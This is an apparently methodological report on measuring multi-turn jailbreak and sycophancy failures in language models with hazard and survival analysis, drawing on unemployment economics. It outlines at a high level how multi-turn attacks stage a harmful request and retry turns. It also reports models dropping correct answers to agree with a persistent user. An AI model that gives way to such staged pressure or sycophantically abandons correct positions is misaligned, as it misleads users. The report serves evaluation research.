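# Does a language model become easier to manipulate as a conversation goes on, or do some prompts give way sooner than others?

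## The question and the quantities it is asked about

A multi-turn attack is an attempt to make a language model misbehave over several messages in one conversation. Such attacks succeed more often in total when the attacker may send more messages. The total would rise in much the same way even if the conversation had no effect on the model and some requests were simply easier to get through than others, because the easy ones would succeed early and the hard ones late or never. People who build these attacks nevertheless tend to conclude that a long conversation makes the model easier to manipulate. Labour economists have argued since the 1970s about a question of the same form, whether being out of work itself makes it harder to find a job, and much of the methodology for answering such questions comes from them.

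### One curve and two explanations

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of whether models keep to a correct position under sustained disagreement. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 5, one of Anthropic's models, 100 requests for advice that each assumed a stereotype was true. A second language model played a user who believed the stereotype and kept arguing for it, one sentence at a time, for up to 25 turns. Claude Sonnet 5 had endorsed the stereotype in 9 of the 100 conversations by turn 5, 15 by turn 10, 18 by turn 15, 20 by turn 20 and 21 by the end.

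The five numbers are consistent with two explanations. In the first, which is the popular one, every challenge leaves the model somewhat easier to move. The total keeps climbing because the pressure accumulates, and it climbs more slowly after turn 5 because the stereotypes on which the model has not yet given way are the ones on which it was firmest to begin with. In the second, no challenge has any lasting effect. Every challenge has the same fair chance of success on a couple of dozen stereotypes that the model resists poorly, and a chance close to zero on the rest, so the total also climbs fast and then flattens. *AutoAdv* (2025), which describes an automated attack system, reports 35 percent success in one turn and 86 percent in five, and suggests that long exchanges "erode" the model's defences. A later version repeats the claim while reporting that each extra turn adds less.

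### Attacks, turns and failures

The literature uses "prompt" both for the goal under test and for the text an attacker types to achieve it. This report uses "prompt" only for the goal, such as one of the 100 stereotype questions, and calls the text a "message". A turn is one user message plus the model's reply, with the earlier conversation still in the model's context. A fresh attempt starts in a new conversation, with no earlier messages or replies in context.

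Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the usual attack pattern in *MT-JailBench*, a framework for comparing attacks on equal terms. The attacker spreads the aim over the conversation so that each message may look harmless by itself. Early messages set up a context in which the model cooperates, and the harmful request becomes explicit late in the conversation. Attack programs also retry a turn with a reworded message, or roll the conversation back to an earlier point and continue from there. A rollback to the middle of a conversation is neither a new turn nor a fresh attempt, and a success logged at turn 5 may have taken thirty queries.

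This report is about when models fail, and there are two kinds of failure. The first is a jailbreak, in which the model complies with a request that its developers trained it to refuse. Another language model usually judges whether a reply counts as compliance, and the verdicts vary a great deal. For example, one attack that Zhang and colleagues ran against GPT-4o had a success rate of 86.8 percent under the attack's own judge and 17.6 percent when three judges had to agree.

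The other kind of failure is a form of sycophancy in which the model gives a correct answer and then abandons it because the user objects. Counting reversals is not enough to measure this. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study that replayed committed answers with and without a line of pushback in eleven models, points out that such a count does not separate models that correct their own mistakes from models that give in to the user. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, avoid this problem by keeping only conversations whose first answer was correct. Tang and colleagues also keep conversations with a wrong first answer and record them as failures at turn 1. This makes no difference for Claude Sonnet 5 and the stereotypes, where no first answer was wrong. But on a companion set of 100 questions with false factual premises, the small model Olmo3-7b-Instruct has 37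 failures recorded before the user has applied any pressure.

How strictly failure is defined also matters. In the stereotype conversations, a reply counts as a failure only if the model asserts the stereotype in its own voice, as a general truth. A reply that advises a traveller to act as if everyone in some country were a thief does not count, even if the advice is bad.

### Hazard, survival and censoring

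Let T be the turn at which a conversation first fails. The hazard at turn t is the probability of failure at that turn among conversations that have not failed before it:

h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t)

When time runs continuously, hazard is a rate and can exceed one; Panis, Schmidt and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Response Times and Other Types of Time-to-Event Data*, give the example of two events per second. With whole turns it is an ordinary conditional probability. To survive three turns a conversation must get through the first, then the second, then the third, so the probability of surviving past turn t is a product:

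S(t) = P(T > t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

Cumulative success, the figure that attack papers normally plot, is 1 − S(t). It can never fall.

A hypothetical test runs one conversation for each of ten prompts, with a limit of four turns. Two conversations fail at turn 1, two at turn 2, one at turn 3 and one at turn 4. A server fault cuts one off after turn 2, before any failure, and the other three reach the limit without failing.

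| Turn | At risk | Failures | Ended without failure | Hazard | Survival | Cumulative success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

Each hazard is the number of failures divided by the number of conversations at risk when the turn begins. At turn 3, five conversations are at risk, because four have failed and the server fault has removed another. Survival at turn 3 is 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.48.

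The four conversations that ended without failing are censored, meaning that their first failure, if any, would come after the last turn observed. Excluding them would leave six failures in six conversations. Counting the interrupted one as a full survivor would give a success rate of 60 percent. The table gives 64 percent because it includes the interrupted conversation for the two turns observed, then uses the remaining conversations to estimate what would have happened in it afterward. This is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which multiplies together the terms 1 − d/r for each turn, where d is the number of failures at that turn and r is the number of conversations still at risk. *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* (Kaplan and Meier, 1958) introduced the method.

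The method assumes that a censored conversation resembles the others that had reached the same turn. Kaplan and Meier warned that this assumption "deserves careful scrutiny", and the warning applies to attacks on language models. An attack program that drops unpromising conversations violates the assumption, because the conversations it keeps are easier to break, so the estimated hazards for later turns are too high. A turn limit fixed in advance does not cause this bias.

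Averages can also mislead. Tang and colleagues report a mean collapse turn of 21.5 for Claude Sonnet 5 on the stereotypes, but they count the 79 conversations that didn't collapse as if they had collapsed at turn 25. The other 21 must have collapsed at around turn 8 on average.

Cumulative success, in the last column of the table, more than triples from 0.20 to 0.64, while the hazard stays roughly constant. The ten conversations include six failures over 27 conversation-turns at risk, or 0.22 per turn. A constant hazard of 0.22 would produce cumulative success of 0.22, 0.40, 0.53 and 0.63, close to the values in the table. Shrinking gains in cumulative success don't show that the hazard is falling either, because the number of new failures drops from two to one even though a surviving conversation's chance of failure does not drop. For this reason, Panis and colleagues recommend plotting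 the hazard itself. They construct an example in which the hazards of two conditions cross twice while the cumulative curves never cross.

But the estimates are noisy. With four conversations at risk, the standard error of the last hazard is about 0.22, nearly as large as the estimate itself. This matters because the claim that models weaken is mostly about late turns, which always have the fewest surviving conversations. *Survival prediction models* (Suresh, Severn and Ghosh, 2022) describes a common way to arrange the data so that the available information can be pooled. Each conversation gets one row for each turn it reached (27 rows in the example), marked yes or no for failure. Ordinary methods for predicting a binary outcome then apply.

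### What "susceptibility rises with length" could mean

A transcript from Tang and colleagues shows that "easier to manipulate" can mean several things. In it, DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explains that traffic lights detect cars by sensing metal, while the simulated user insists that the road has weight sensors. The model still holds its position at full strength at turn 9 but gives in at turn 12.

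The model may have given way at turn 12 because of the number of turns alone. If so, eleven exchanges about the weather would have had the same effect as eleven about traffic lights. Or the accumulated content may matter, because the model's next reply is based on text that now includes eleven rounds of argument for weight sensors. In that case, pasting the same text into one long message would have had the same effect. Or earlier outcomes, meaning the model's own answers, may matter. A small concession at turn 10 or 11 would make a larger one at turn 12 the natural continuation, whereas a run of refusals might make another refusal more likely.

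All of these are duration dependence in the broad sense, meaning that the conversation so far changes the hazard of the same prompt, but they call for different experiments. Records of first failures are a poor way to tell them apart. Every conversation that reaches turn 12 has exactly eleven non-failures behind it, so the number of earlier turns always equals the number of times the model has held out. Telling them apart requires a finer measure, such as the score from 0 to 4 that Tang and colleagues give each reply for how firmly it keeps to the correct position. Their treatment of the small Olmo models also happens to separate turn count from content slightly. Those models saw only the ten most recent turns, so late in a conversation the turn count kept rising while the visible text stayed about the same length.

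A change in what the attacker asks is a separate matter. The simulated user in the traffic-light conversation had to bring a new argument every turn and could choose among 24 tactics. It equivocated at turn 9 and challenged the model directly at turn 12. The transcript doesn't show whether the same direct challenge would have worked at turn 2. The problem is sharper with jailbreaks. If the harmful request only becomes explicit at turn 6, the hazard is close to zero before then, because nobody has asked for anything harmful, and it jumps at turn 6. The same jump would appear even if the model's susceptibility never changed.

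Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, distinguished similar possibilities in labour markets by imagining that each person draws a ball from an urn in every period, with a red ball meaning that the event happens. In the first case, the urns differ in their mix of colours and never change, so they correspond to prompts of unequal difficulty. In the second, the urns start alike, but each draw changes the urn in a way that depends on the colour drawn. These urns correspond to models whose own replies affect what follows. In the third, somebody swaps balls between draws regardless of the colour drawn, which resembles a scripted attack that adds the same text however the model answers. Heckman and Borjas (1980), in *Does Unemployment Cause Future Unemployment?*, likewise distinguished dependence on the length of a spell of unemployment from dependence on the number of earlier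 spells.

### The unemployment problem

The longer people have been out of work, the smaller the share who find a job in the next week or month. Bhagia (2023), in *Duration Dependence and Heterogeneity*, calls this pattern well established, apart from a spike when unemployment benefits run out, and gives two possible explanations. One is that being out of work lowers a person's chances, because skills and contacts can fade and employers may hold a long gap against an applicant. The other is that some workers are more employable than others, or in more of a hurry to find work, and they leave unemployment first. The group still looking after six months contains fewer of these workers, so a smaller share of it finds jobs even though nobody's own chances have changed.

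Economists call the first effect true duration dependence and the second spurious duration dependence. Elbers and Ridder (1982), in *True and Spurious Duration Dependence*, showed that the two can be separated under certain assumptions. Abbring, van den Berg and van Ours (2002), in *The Anatomy of Unemployment Dynamics*, call the second "dynamic sorting", a more descriptive term. The distinction matters for policy, as Heckman illustrates with two older theories. Edmund Phelps argued in 1972 that a short-term programme against unemployment lowers it in the long run, because people who stay in work do not lose experience. Cripps and Tarling assumed in 1974 that workers differ and that a spell of unemployment does not change them, and in their model the same programme has no long-run effect.

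The worry about jobseekers is that their hazard of finding work falls the longer they are unemployed, whereas the claim about language models is that their hazard of failing rises as a conversation goes on. Sorting lowers the observed hazard in both cases. It can therefore be mistaken for the damage people suspect unemployment does to jobseekers, but it hides any damage a conversation does to a model. A model could weaken at every turn while the hazard across all prompts stayed flat or fell.

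### Resetting conversations or repairing prompts

Suppose there are two models. One has a constant hazard of 0.22 per turn, as in the table. The other's hazard starts at 0.05 and rises by five percentage points with each turn of the same conversation. Over eight turns, an attacker succeeds against the constant model 87 percent of the time and against the weakening one 88 percent, a difference too small for an evaluation of ordinary size to detect. If the developers cap conversations at four turns and the attacker opens a second one, the total success rate stays at 87 percent against the constant model but falls to 66 percent against the weakening one.

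Unless attackers give up after one try, capping the length of a conversation or resetting it helps only if the conversation's history makes the model easier to manipulate. Neither measure helps a model whose hazard for each prompt stays the same from turn to turn, even if some prompts have higher hazards than others. Developers of such a model would do better to find the prompts with the highest hazards and train the model on those.

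## What mixing easy and hard prompts does to the hazard curve

A group's hazard can fall even though no member's hazard changes. Proschan (2000), in *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate*, first published in 1963, found a case in the air-conditioning systems of a fleet of jet airplanes. In the pooled records, a system seemed to become less likely to fail the longer it had run since its last failure. Each airplane's failure rate was constant, but the rate differed from airplane to airplane. Most of the long runs came from airplanes with low failure rates, so the pooled rate for long runs was low.

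*Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) collects cases of this kind. For example, the rate at which released convicts reoffend declines with time since release. There might be two groups, the reformed and the incorrigible, each with a constant risk, although people usually infer that each person's risk declines. If 80 percent of a population have a hazard of 0.06 and the rest have 0.01, the observed hazard starts at 0.05 and falls toward 0.01 as the high-risk group leaves.

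### Two kinds of prompt

Suppose that at every turn, regardless of what came earlier in the conversation, a model fails with probability 0.40 on half of a benchmark's prompts (the easy ones for an attacker) and 0.02 on the other half. An evaluator runs one conversation for each of 100 prompts. At turn 1, the model fails on average on 20 of the 50 easy prompts and 1 of the 50 hard ones, for a hazard of 0.21. That leaves 30 easy prompts and 49 hard ones, so the easy share has dropped from 50 percent to 38 percent. At turn 2, the model fails in about 13 of the remaining 79 conversations, for a hazard of 0.164.

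| Turn | Easy share of conversations at risk | Hazard | Cumulative success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.210 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 38% | 0.164 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 27% | 0.124 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 19% | 0.091 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 12% | 0.067 | 0.51 |

Every prompt is exactly as easy at turn 5 as it was at turn 1, yet by turn 5 the hazard is less than a third of what it was at the start. From the hazard column alone, a reader might wrongly conclude that the model becomes more resistant as the attacker persists. The last column alone might lead them to the opposite mistake, that persistence weakens the model's resistance.

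### How fast sorting lowers the hazard

The same thing happens with any mix of constant chances, and a short derivation gives the size of the drop. Let p be a prompt's chance of failure per turn, with mean h(t) and variance v(t) among the conversations that reach turn t. The mean is the observed hazard, because the share of a group that fails is the average of its members' chances.

A conversation with chance p gets through turn t with probability 1 − p. The conversations that reach turn t + 1 are therefore the ones from turn t, weighted by 1 − p, and their average chance is

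h(t+1) = E[p(1 − p)] / E[1 − p] = (h(t) − E[p²]) / (1 − h(t))

where E is the average over the conversations at risk at turn t. Since E[p²] equals v(t) + h(t)², this simplifies to

h(t+1) = h(t) − v(t) / (1 − h(t))

A variance cannot be negative, so the hazard cannot rise. It stays level if all remaining prompts have the same chance, and otherwise it falls. In the example, each prompt's chance differs from the turn 1 mean by 0.19, so the variance is 0.19² = 0.0361. Dividing this by 0.79 gives a drop of 0.046, from 0.210 to 0.164.

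The formula also explains why the drops shrink. Once most of the easy prompts have given way, the remaining prompts have similar hazards, so the variance is small and the overall hazard settles near the hard prompts' 0.02.

Real prompts presumably don't come in two kinds. A convenient way to describe a continuous spread is the beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, a and b. Its mean is a/(a + b), and for a given mean the spread is narrower when a and b are larger. If p follows this distribution at the start, the survivors of each turn again follow a beta distribution, with b larger by one. The hazard is therefore

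h(t) = a / (a + b + t − 1)

Statisticians call the resulting distribution of failure turns beta-geometric. With a = 1 and b = 3, the hazards over five turns are 0.250, 0.200, 0.167, 0.143 and 0.125. With a = 10 and b = 30, the prompts are just as easy on average but vary much less, and the hazard falls only from 0.250 to 0.227. The two-type hazard levels off above zero, but this one keeps falling toward zero because the beta distribution always includes some prompts harder than any given level. Survival eventually falls as a power of the number of turns, as it also does with repeated attempts in fresh conversations. If the failure turns are beta-geometric, a plot of 1/h(t) against t should be a straight line with slope 1/a.

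### A real rise under a falling curve

Now suppose that the popular explanation is right and every prompt's chance of giving way grows by 10 percent with each turn. Over the first three turns, the chance rises from 0.40 to 0.44 to 0.484 for easy prompts and from 0.02 to 0.022 to 0.0242 for hard ones. The observed hazard still falls by about half over the first four turns, from 0.210 to 0.181, 0.144 and then 0.106, even though the model is becoming easier to manipulate on every prompt.

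The formula needs one more term to cover this case. If r(t) is the average change in p from turn t to turn t + 1 among conversations that survive turn t, then

h(t+1) = h(t) + r(t) − v(t) / (1 − h(t))

Vaupel and Zhang, in *Attrition in heterogeneous cohorts*, proved the corresponding result for continuous time, where the change in a cohort's hazard equals the average change in its members' hazards minus the variance of those hazards. The divisor 1 − h(t) appears only because turns are discrete. In the example, sorting subtracts 0.046 from the hazard between turns 1 and 2, while the growth in individual chances adds only 0.016. Every prompt's chance would have to grow by 28 percent between those turns for the observed hazard to stay level.

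Once few easy prompts remain, their removal no longer hides the rise in hazard. The observed hazard falls to its minimum of 0.042 at turn 8 and begins to climb at turn 9, when almost all the remaining prompts are hard. An evaluation limited to five turns would end before this rise. Vaupel and Yashin make the same point about equipment that includes some defective devices, whose early breakdowns produce a high initial failure rate. An observer who stops watching early sees only a falling failure rate, though no individual device is becoming more reliable.

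How large the concealed effect can be depends on the shape of the distribution of differences between prompts as well as on its spread. In *The Deviant Dynamics of Death in Heterogeneous Populations*, Vaupel and Yashin assume that each person has a fixed multiplier on a common hazard, with a population mean of 1, and compare the hazard of a person whose multiplier is 1 with that of the whole cohort. When the multipliers have a variance of 1, the individual hazard is 1.6 to 2 times the cohort's once half the population has died, and 3 to 10 times once 90 percent have died, depending on the shape of the distribution. So as fewer people survive, the gap grows and becomes harder to estimate without knowing that shape.

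### Reading the shape of a curve

Cumulative success can rise and flatten whether individual chances are growing, constant or shrinking, so only the shape of the hazard is worth reading.

A falling hazard has three possible explanations, which can occur together. The prompts may differ in difficulty while each one's chance of giving way stays constant. The model may be becoming harder to manipulate, perhaps because its own refusals are now part of the text it continues, or the attacker may have used the best messages first. Or the model may be becoming easier to manipulate, but too slowly to offset the loss of the easy prompts, which give way first and drop out.

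Labour economists have explained similar curves in quite different ways. *Duration Dependence and Job Search over the Spell* (2025) attributes 86 to 90 percent of the decline in employers' callbacks to sorting, meaning changes in who is still looking. In French data from 1982 to 1994, Abbring and colleagues found that sorting accounted for the observed decline over the first six quarters of unemployment. In American data, Bhagia attributes only a quarter of the decline over the first five months to sorting, but most of the decline over 48 weeks. These results need not conflict, because the outcomes and countries differ. In each case, the researchers needed more than the shape of the curve to explain the decline.

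The observed hazard and the individual hazard also differ at one point in Bhagia's estimates. Many people leave unemployment just as their benefits run out. Afterward, a given person's chance of leaving stays constant, but the observed rate keeps falling because many of the more employable people have already left. An attack that uses its strongest message at a fixed turn could likewise make later turns look unusually safe, even though the model had not become more resistant.

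If all the prompts were equally easy, a flat hazard would mean that their chance of giving way stayed constant from turn to turn. But if they differ, sorting pulls the hazard down as the easier prompts give way first, so something else must be pushing it up by the same amount. Since benchmark builders usually choose prompts of varied difficulty, a flat hazard over many turns is some evidence that individual prompts become more likely to give way as the conversation goes on.

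A rising hazard is even more informative, because fixed differences between prompts cannot produce it when each prompt's chance of failure is constant across turns. Something must have changed between turns, though not necessarily the model's susceptibility. In Tang and colleagues' stereotype conversations with Claude Sonnet 5, no conversation failed at turn 1 and some failed soon after, but turn 1 contained only the opening question and the user did not begin to argue until turn 2. Hazards also rise if the attacker moves from preparation to an explicit request, adapts the wording to earlier refusals, or stops pursuing unpromising conversations. If the judge reads the whole transcript and grades long ones more leniently, the measured hazard can rise without any change in the replies.

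Even a rise due entirely to the model can come from just a few prompts, if the model's resistance to them falls quickly while its resistance to the rest stays the same. The formula gives a rise whenever the average increase in hazard among survivors is larger than the effect of sorting.

Some hazard curves rise and then fall. Vaupel and Yashin show how mixing two groups can produce this shape, using divorce, whose observed rate tends to peak some years into marriage. In their calculation, 95 percent of couples face a steadily growing risk and the other 5 percent never divorce. The observed rate climbs at first, then drops as the couples at risk divorce and those who never will make up more of the remainder, even though no couple's own risk falls. Likewise, if a model never gives way on some prompts and weakens steadily on the others, its hazard curve will rise and then fall, and the turn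 at which it peaks won't show when the model is weakest.

Sorting distorts averages of other quantities in the same way. Vaupel and Yashin imagine a fish species in which fat individuals die sooner. Every fish might gain weight between ages three and four while the average weight of the survivors stays the same. Tang and colleagues score each reply from 0 to 4 for how firmly it holds its position. If an analyst averages this score only over conversations that have not yet failed, the average could hold steady even while replies become less firm in every conversation, because the least firm conversations fail and drop out of the average.

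Random assignment does not remove the problem either. Suppose that developers add a defensive instruction to a random half of the conversations in the two-type example, and that it lowers the chance of success on easy prompts from 0.40 to 0.30 at every turn. At turn 1 the hazard is 0.160 with the instruction and 0.210 without it, but at turn 4 it is 0.095 with the instruction and 0.091 without, and at turn 5 it is 0.078 and 0.067. The instruction helps just as much at turn 5 as at turn 1, but it appears to do harm in the later turns because it has kept more easy prompts in the group still at risk. Cumulative success over all five turns correctly shows the benefit, at 46 percent with the instruction and 51 percent without, because it compares the two groups as they were randomly assigned.

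If tactics are not assigned at random, hidden differences between conversations can also make useless tactics look effective. Gaure, Røed and Zhang (2004), in *Time and Causality*, simulated jobseekers whose chances of finding work never changed and who sometimes entered a training programme that had no effect. Those with better prospects were more likely to enter the programme. An analysis that ignored these differences would wrongly find that the chance of finding work fell over time and that training raised it. An attack program that saves a tactic for promising conversations would likewise make that tactic look more effective than it is.

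### A sharper test of constant chances

If each prompt's chance of success stays constant from turn to turn, the hazard cannot rise, and how it can fall is also limited. Suppose the hazards at turns 1 and 2 are 0.20 and 0.19. The drop of 0.01 implies that the chances vary little across prompts, with a variance of 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.008. The hazard at turn 3 must then lie between 0.178 and 0.190. It reaches the lower limit if 83 percent of prompts have a chance of 0.24 and the rest can never succeed. It reaches the upper limit if about 1 percent of prompts succeed immediately and all the others have a chance of 0.19. A hazard of 0.10 at turn 3 would therefore rule out every mix of constant chances, even though the curve falls throughout.

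The general version starts from the fact that a prompt with constant chance p survives t turns with probability (1 − p)^t. The survival curve for the whole group is the average of these:

S(t) = E[(1 − p)^t]

The values S(1), S(2), S(3) and so on are thus the averages of 1 − p, its square, its cube and so on, which mathematicians call the moments of 1 − p. Which sequences of numbers can be the moments of a quantity between 0 and 1 is known as the Hausdorff moment problem, which Pham Ngoc (2007), in *Statistical minimax approach of the Hausdorff moment problem*, dates to 1921. The answer is that the sequence, which starts from S(0) = 1, must be completely monotone. This means that the following expressions, and all the later ones in the same pattern, are never negative:

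S(t) − S(t+1)

S(t) − 2S(t+1) + S(t+2)

S(t) − 3S(t+1) + 3S(t+2) − S(t+3)

With constant chances, the three expressions equal the averages of (1 − p)^t times p, p² and p³, so none of them can be negative. The converse, that any sequence that meets all the conditions comes from some mix of constant chances, is harder to prove. *Characterizations of the Extended Geometric, Harris, Negative Binomial and Gamma Distributions* uses Hausdorff's theorem to prove the equivalent result for the distribution of failure times.

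An evaluation with a turn limit observes only the beginning of the sequence, and then the differences alone are not enough. Survival of 0.50 after one turn and 0.20 after two satisfies every difference that can be computed from those turns. But the hazard has risen from 0.50 to 0.60, which constant chances forbid. A useful extra check involves f(t), the share of all conversations that fail at turn t. For any three consecutive turns, constant chances require

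f(t)² ≤ f(t−1) × f(t+1)

This property is called log-convexity, and *Optimal dividend problem for a generalized compound Poisson risk model* (2013) notes that every completely monotone distribution has it. The lower limit of 0.178 in the example above follows from log-convexity.

A curve that fails the test shows that individual chances changed, but not in which direction. In the example where every chance grows by 10 percent a turn, the hazards at the first two turns are 0.210 and 0.181. Any mix of constant chances with those hazards would have a hazard of at least 0.150 at turn 3, but the actual value is 0.144. The hazard falls *too fast* for constant chances because the chances are rising. Their growth widens the gap between easy and hard prompts, so the easy ones give way sooner than they otherwise would. The steep fall therefore doesn't mean that the model is getting firmer.

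Passing the test, however, does not prove that each prompt's chance of giving way stays the same from turn to turn. For example, a survival curve of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on passes. It could come from prompts whose constant chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, or from identical prompts on which the model becomes firmer, with a hazard of 1/2 at turn 1, 1/3 at turn 2 and 1/4 at turn 3. In the study of mortality, *The Deviant Dynamics* notes that any cohort's survival curve could also come from a population of identical people.

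A population in which the model weakens on every prompt can produce the same curve. Suppose a prompt with multiplier z has hazards of 1 − exp(−1.5z), 1 − exp(−2.5z) and 1 − exp(−3.5z) at the first three turns, with the amount in the exponent growing by z each turn after that. For a prompt with z = 0.1, the hazard rises from 14 to 22 to 30 percent. If the multipliers follow a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance 2, a common choice of distribution in frailty models, the share of all prompts that have not failed after one, two and three turns is again 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. An evaluator who ran each prompt once and recorded only the turn of first failure could not tell the three populations apart, however many conversations the evaluation included.

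Even an analyst who knew that each prompt's chance of giving way stayed constant from turn to turn would struggle to infer the mix of prompts from the curve. Pham Ngoc describes the moment problem as ill-posed, meaning that tiny changes in the moments can correspond to large changes in the underlying distribution. Two quite different mixes of difficulty may therefore produce survival curves that agree to within a fraction of a percentage point.

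### How much data the test needs

Sampling noise weakens the test in practice. In the 10 percent growth example, the true hazard at turn 3 is only 0.006 below the lowest value that constant chances allow. At the usual 5 percent false-alarm rate, the log-convexity check on turns 1 to 3 would need about 140,000 conversations to detect this violation 80 percent of the time. With 1,000 conversations, it would detect the violation about 8 percent of the time, only slightly above the false-alarm rate.

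In simulations, the power of formal versions of the test varies a great deal with the kind of violation. *Likelihood-based Spacings Goodness-of-Fit Statistics for Univariate Shape-constrained Densities* (2022) tests exact failure times, which contain more information than turn counts. With 100 observations, the test rejected complete monotonicity in 89 percent of samples from a distribution whose hazard starts at zero and climbs, 44 percent of samples from the positive half of a normal distribution, and 12 percent of samples from the positive half of a heavier-tailed t distribution. With 1,000 observations, it still missed the violation in half of the t-distribution samples.

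The higher differences are particularly hard to use because each combines more noisy estimates than the one before. In *Testing k-monotonicity of a discrete distribution*, Giguelay and Huet (2017) simulated counts that met the conditions up to the fourth difference and violated the fifth, using the Poisson distributions that should have made the violation easiest to find. Their test still missed it in 76 percent of samples of 1,000 counts and 23 percent of samples of 5,000.

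The Claude Sonnet 5 conversations illustrate this for a typical benchmark. After turn 5, the model failed in 6, 3, 2 and 1 conversations in successive blocks of five turns. If each prompt's chance of failure per turn is constant, so is its chance per block, and the same conditions apply to the blocks. The first three counts pass the log-convexity check, since 3² is less than 6 × 2, but the last three do not, since 2² is more than 3 × 1. With one more failure in turns 21 to 25, the counts would be 6, 3, 2 and 2, and both checks would pass. The fall in hazard from 6.6 percent per block to 1.3 percent is compatible with a model that never changes, one that becomes firmer and one that weakens.

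## Frailty and mixture models and the data each one needs

Labour economists usually separate sorting from duration dependence with the mixed proportional hazard model, which writes a hazard as the product of three factors:

h(t | x, v) = v · h0(t) · exp(x′β)

The baseline hazard h0(t) is the same for every unit and captures any duration dependence. The factor exp(x′β) contains the recorded characteristics x, with β giving the size of their effects. The frailty v is an unobserved constant for each unit that stands for everything else that makes one unit fail sooner than another. In conversation data the unit is a prompt, x might record its subject or the kind of opening message the attacker sends, and v covers the remaining differences in difficulty.

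Van den Berg (2000), in *Duration Models*, notes that hundreds of studies have used this model or a special case of it, although economic theory seldom implies that the factors multiply. In theories of job search, they multiply only under special conditions, such as when workers care nothing about the future. There is no obvious reason to expect them to multiply in conversations either.

Time in the formula is continuous, whereas a conversation moves in turns. Hausman and Woutersen (2005), in *Estimating a Semi-Parametric Duration Model without Specifying Heterogeneity*, face the same problem with unemployment measured in weeks, and add up the baseline over each week. For turns, this gives a probability of failure at turn t, among conversations that reach it, of

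1 − exp(−v · λ(t) · exp(x′β))

where λ(t) is the baseline accumulated over that turn. Without covariates, a prompt with v = 1 and λ(t) = 0.25 fails with probability 22 percent. Doubling v doubles the exponent but not the probability, which rises to 39 percent.

### Gamma frailty

An evaluator who runs each prompt once sees only an average over v. Leaving covariates aside, a prompt with frailty v survives past t with probability exp(−v · H0(t)), where H0(t) is the baseline accumulated up to t. If v follows a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance θ, the average of this expression is

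S(t) = (1 + θH0(t))^(−1/θ)

The observed hazard is minus the slope of S(t), divided by S(t). The slope is −h0(t) · (1 + θH0(t))^(−1/θ − 1), so

h(t) = h0(t) / (1 + θH0(t))

Dividing by 1 + θH0(t) accounts for sorting, because 1/(1 + θH0(t)) is the mean frailty of the prompts that have survived to time t. When θ = 0, all prompts have the same frailty and the observed hazard equals the baseline hazard.

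The formula also runs backwards. Given a survival curve, an analyst can pick any θ and solve for the baseline that goes with it:

H0(t) = (S(t)^(−θ) − 1) / θ

Suppose the observed hazards over eight turns are 1/5, 1/6 and so on down to 1/12. The table gives the hazard of a prompt of average frailty (v = 1) under three values of θ.

| Turn | Observed hazard | Prompt's hazard if θ = 0 | If θ = 1 | If θ = 2 |
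|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.221 | 0.245 |
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.221 | 0.291 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.221 | 0.374 |
| 6 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.221 | 0.448 |
| 8 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.221 | 0.513 |

With θ = 0 the language model becomes harder to manipulate at every turn, with θ = 1 its resistance stays the same, and with θ = 2 its hazard on an average prompt doubles by turn 8. All three values of θ reproduce the observed hazards exactly. Their baseline estimates differ more as fewer conversations survive, because in continuous time the baseline equals the observed hazard times S(t)^(−θ), where S(t) is the share of conversations surviving to time t. A third survive to the end of turn 8, so moving from θ = 0 to θ = 2 multiplies the estimated baseline there by nine.

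### Ord's half-life for AI agents

The same ambiguity arises in a recent debate about AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks on their own. The research organisation METR had tested agents on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, and related their success rates to the time people needed for the same tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. Its success rate would then halve with each fixed increase in task length. Ord took the model's fit to METR's data as indirect evidence that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and that failing any one of them means failing the whole task.

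In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted the data with a Weibull distribution, whose hazard is proportional to t^(k − 1). The hazard is constant when the shape parameter k is 1 and falls over time when k is below 1. Ord accepts the result in the February 2026 post *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The fitted k is below 1 for every agent, mostly around 0.6, and is about 0.37 for people. If an agent completes half of hour-long tasks, a constant hazard implies that it completes 99 percent of tasks lasting 52 seconds. With k = 0.6, it reaches the same reliability only on tasks of about 3 seconds or less.

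The success rates at different lengths come from different tasks. If those tasks differ in risk per minute, pooling them can push k below 1 even when the hazard within each task is constant, so a k below 1 doesn't establish that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Ord raised this possibility about people in 2025, since pooling workers of unequal ability has the same effect. The lower k for people might therefore reflect more varied workers rather than better recovery from mistakes.

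METR had fitted a log-logistic curve, which according to Ord does slightly better than the Weibull. As it happens, gamma frailty with θ = 1 and a Weibull baseline produces exactly this curve:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/m)^a)

Here m is the task length at which half of the attempts succeed, and a is the shape of the baseline. If a = 1, the hazard within each task is constant, and the length at which 80 percent succeed is a quarter of m. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the 2025 data, were 59 minutes for 50 percent and 15 minutes for 80 percent. These are almost exactly the figures we would expect if the hazard were constant within each task but differed between tasks. They don't prove that the hazard was constant, because other values of θ with other baselines would fit them too. Estimates at the extremes are also uncertain. According to Ord, the Weibull and log-logistic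 curves give 99 percent lengths that differ by a factor of 20.

### The argument over identification

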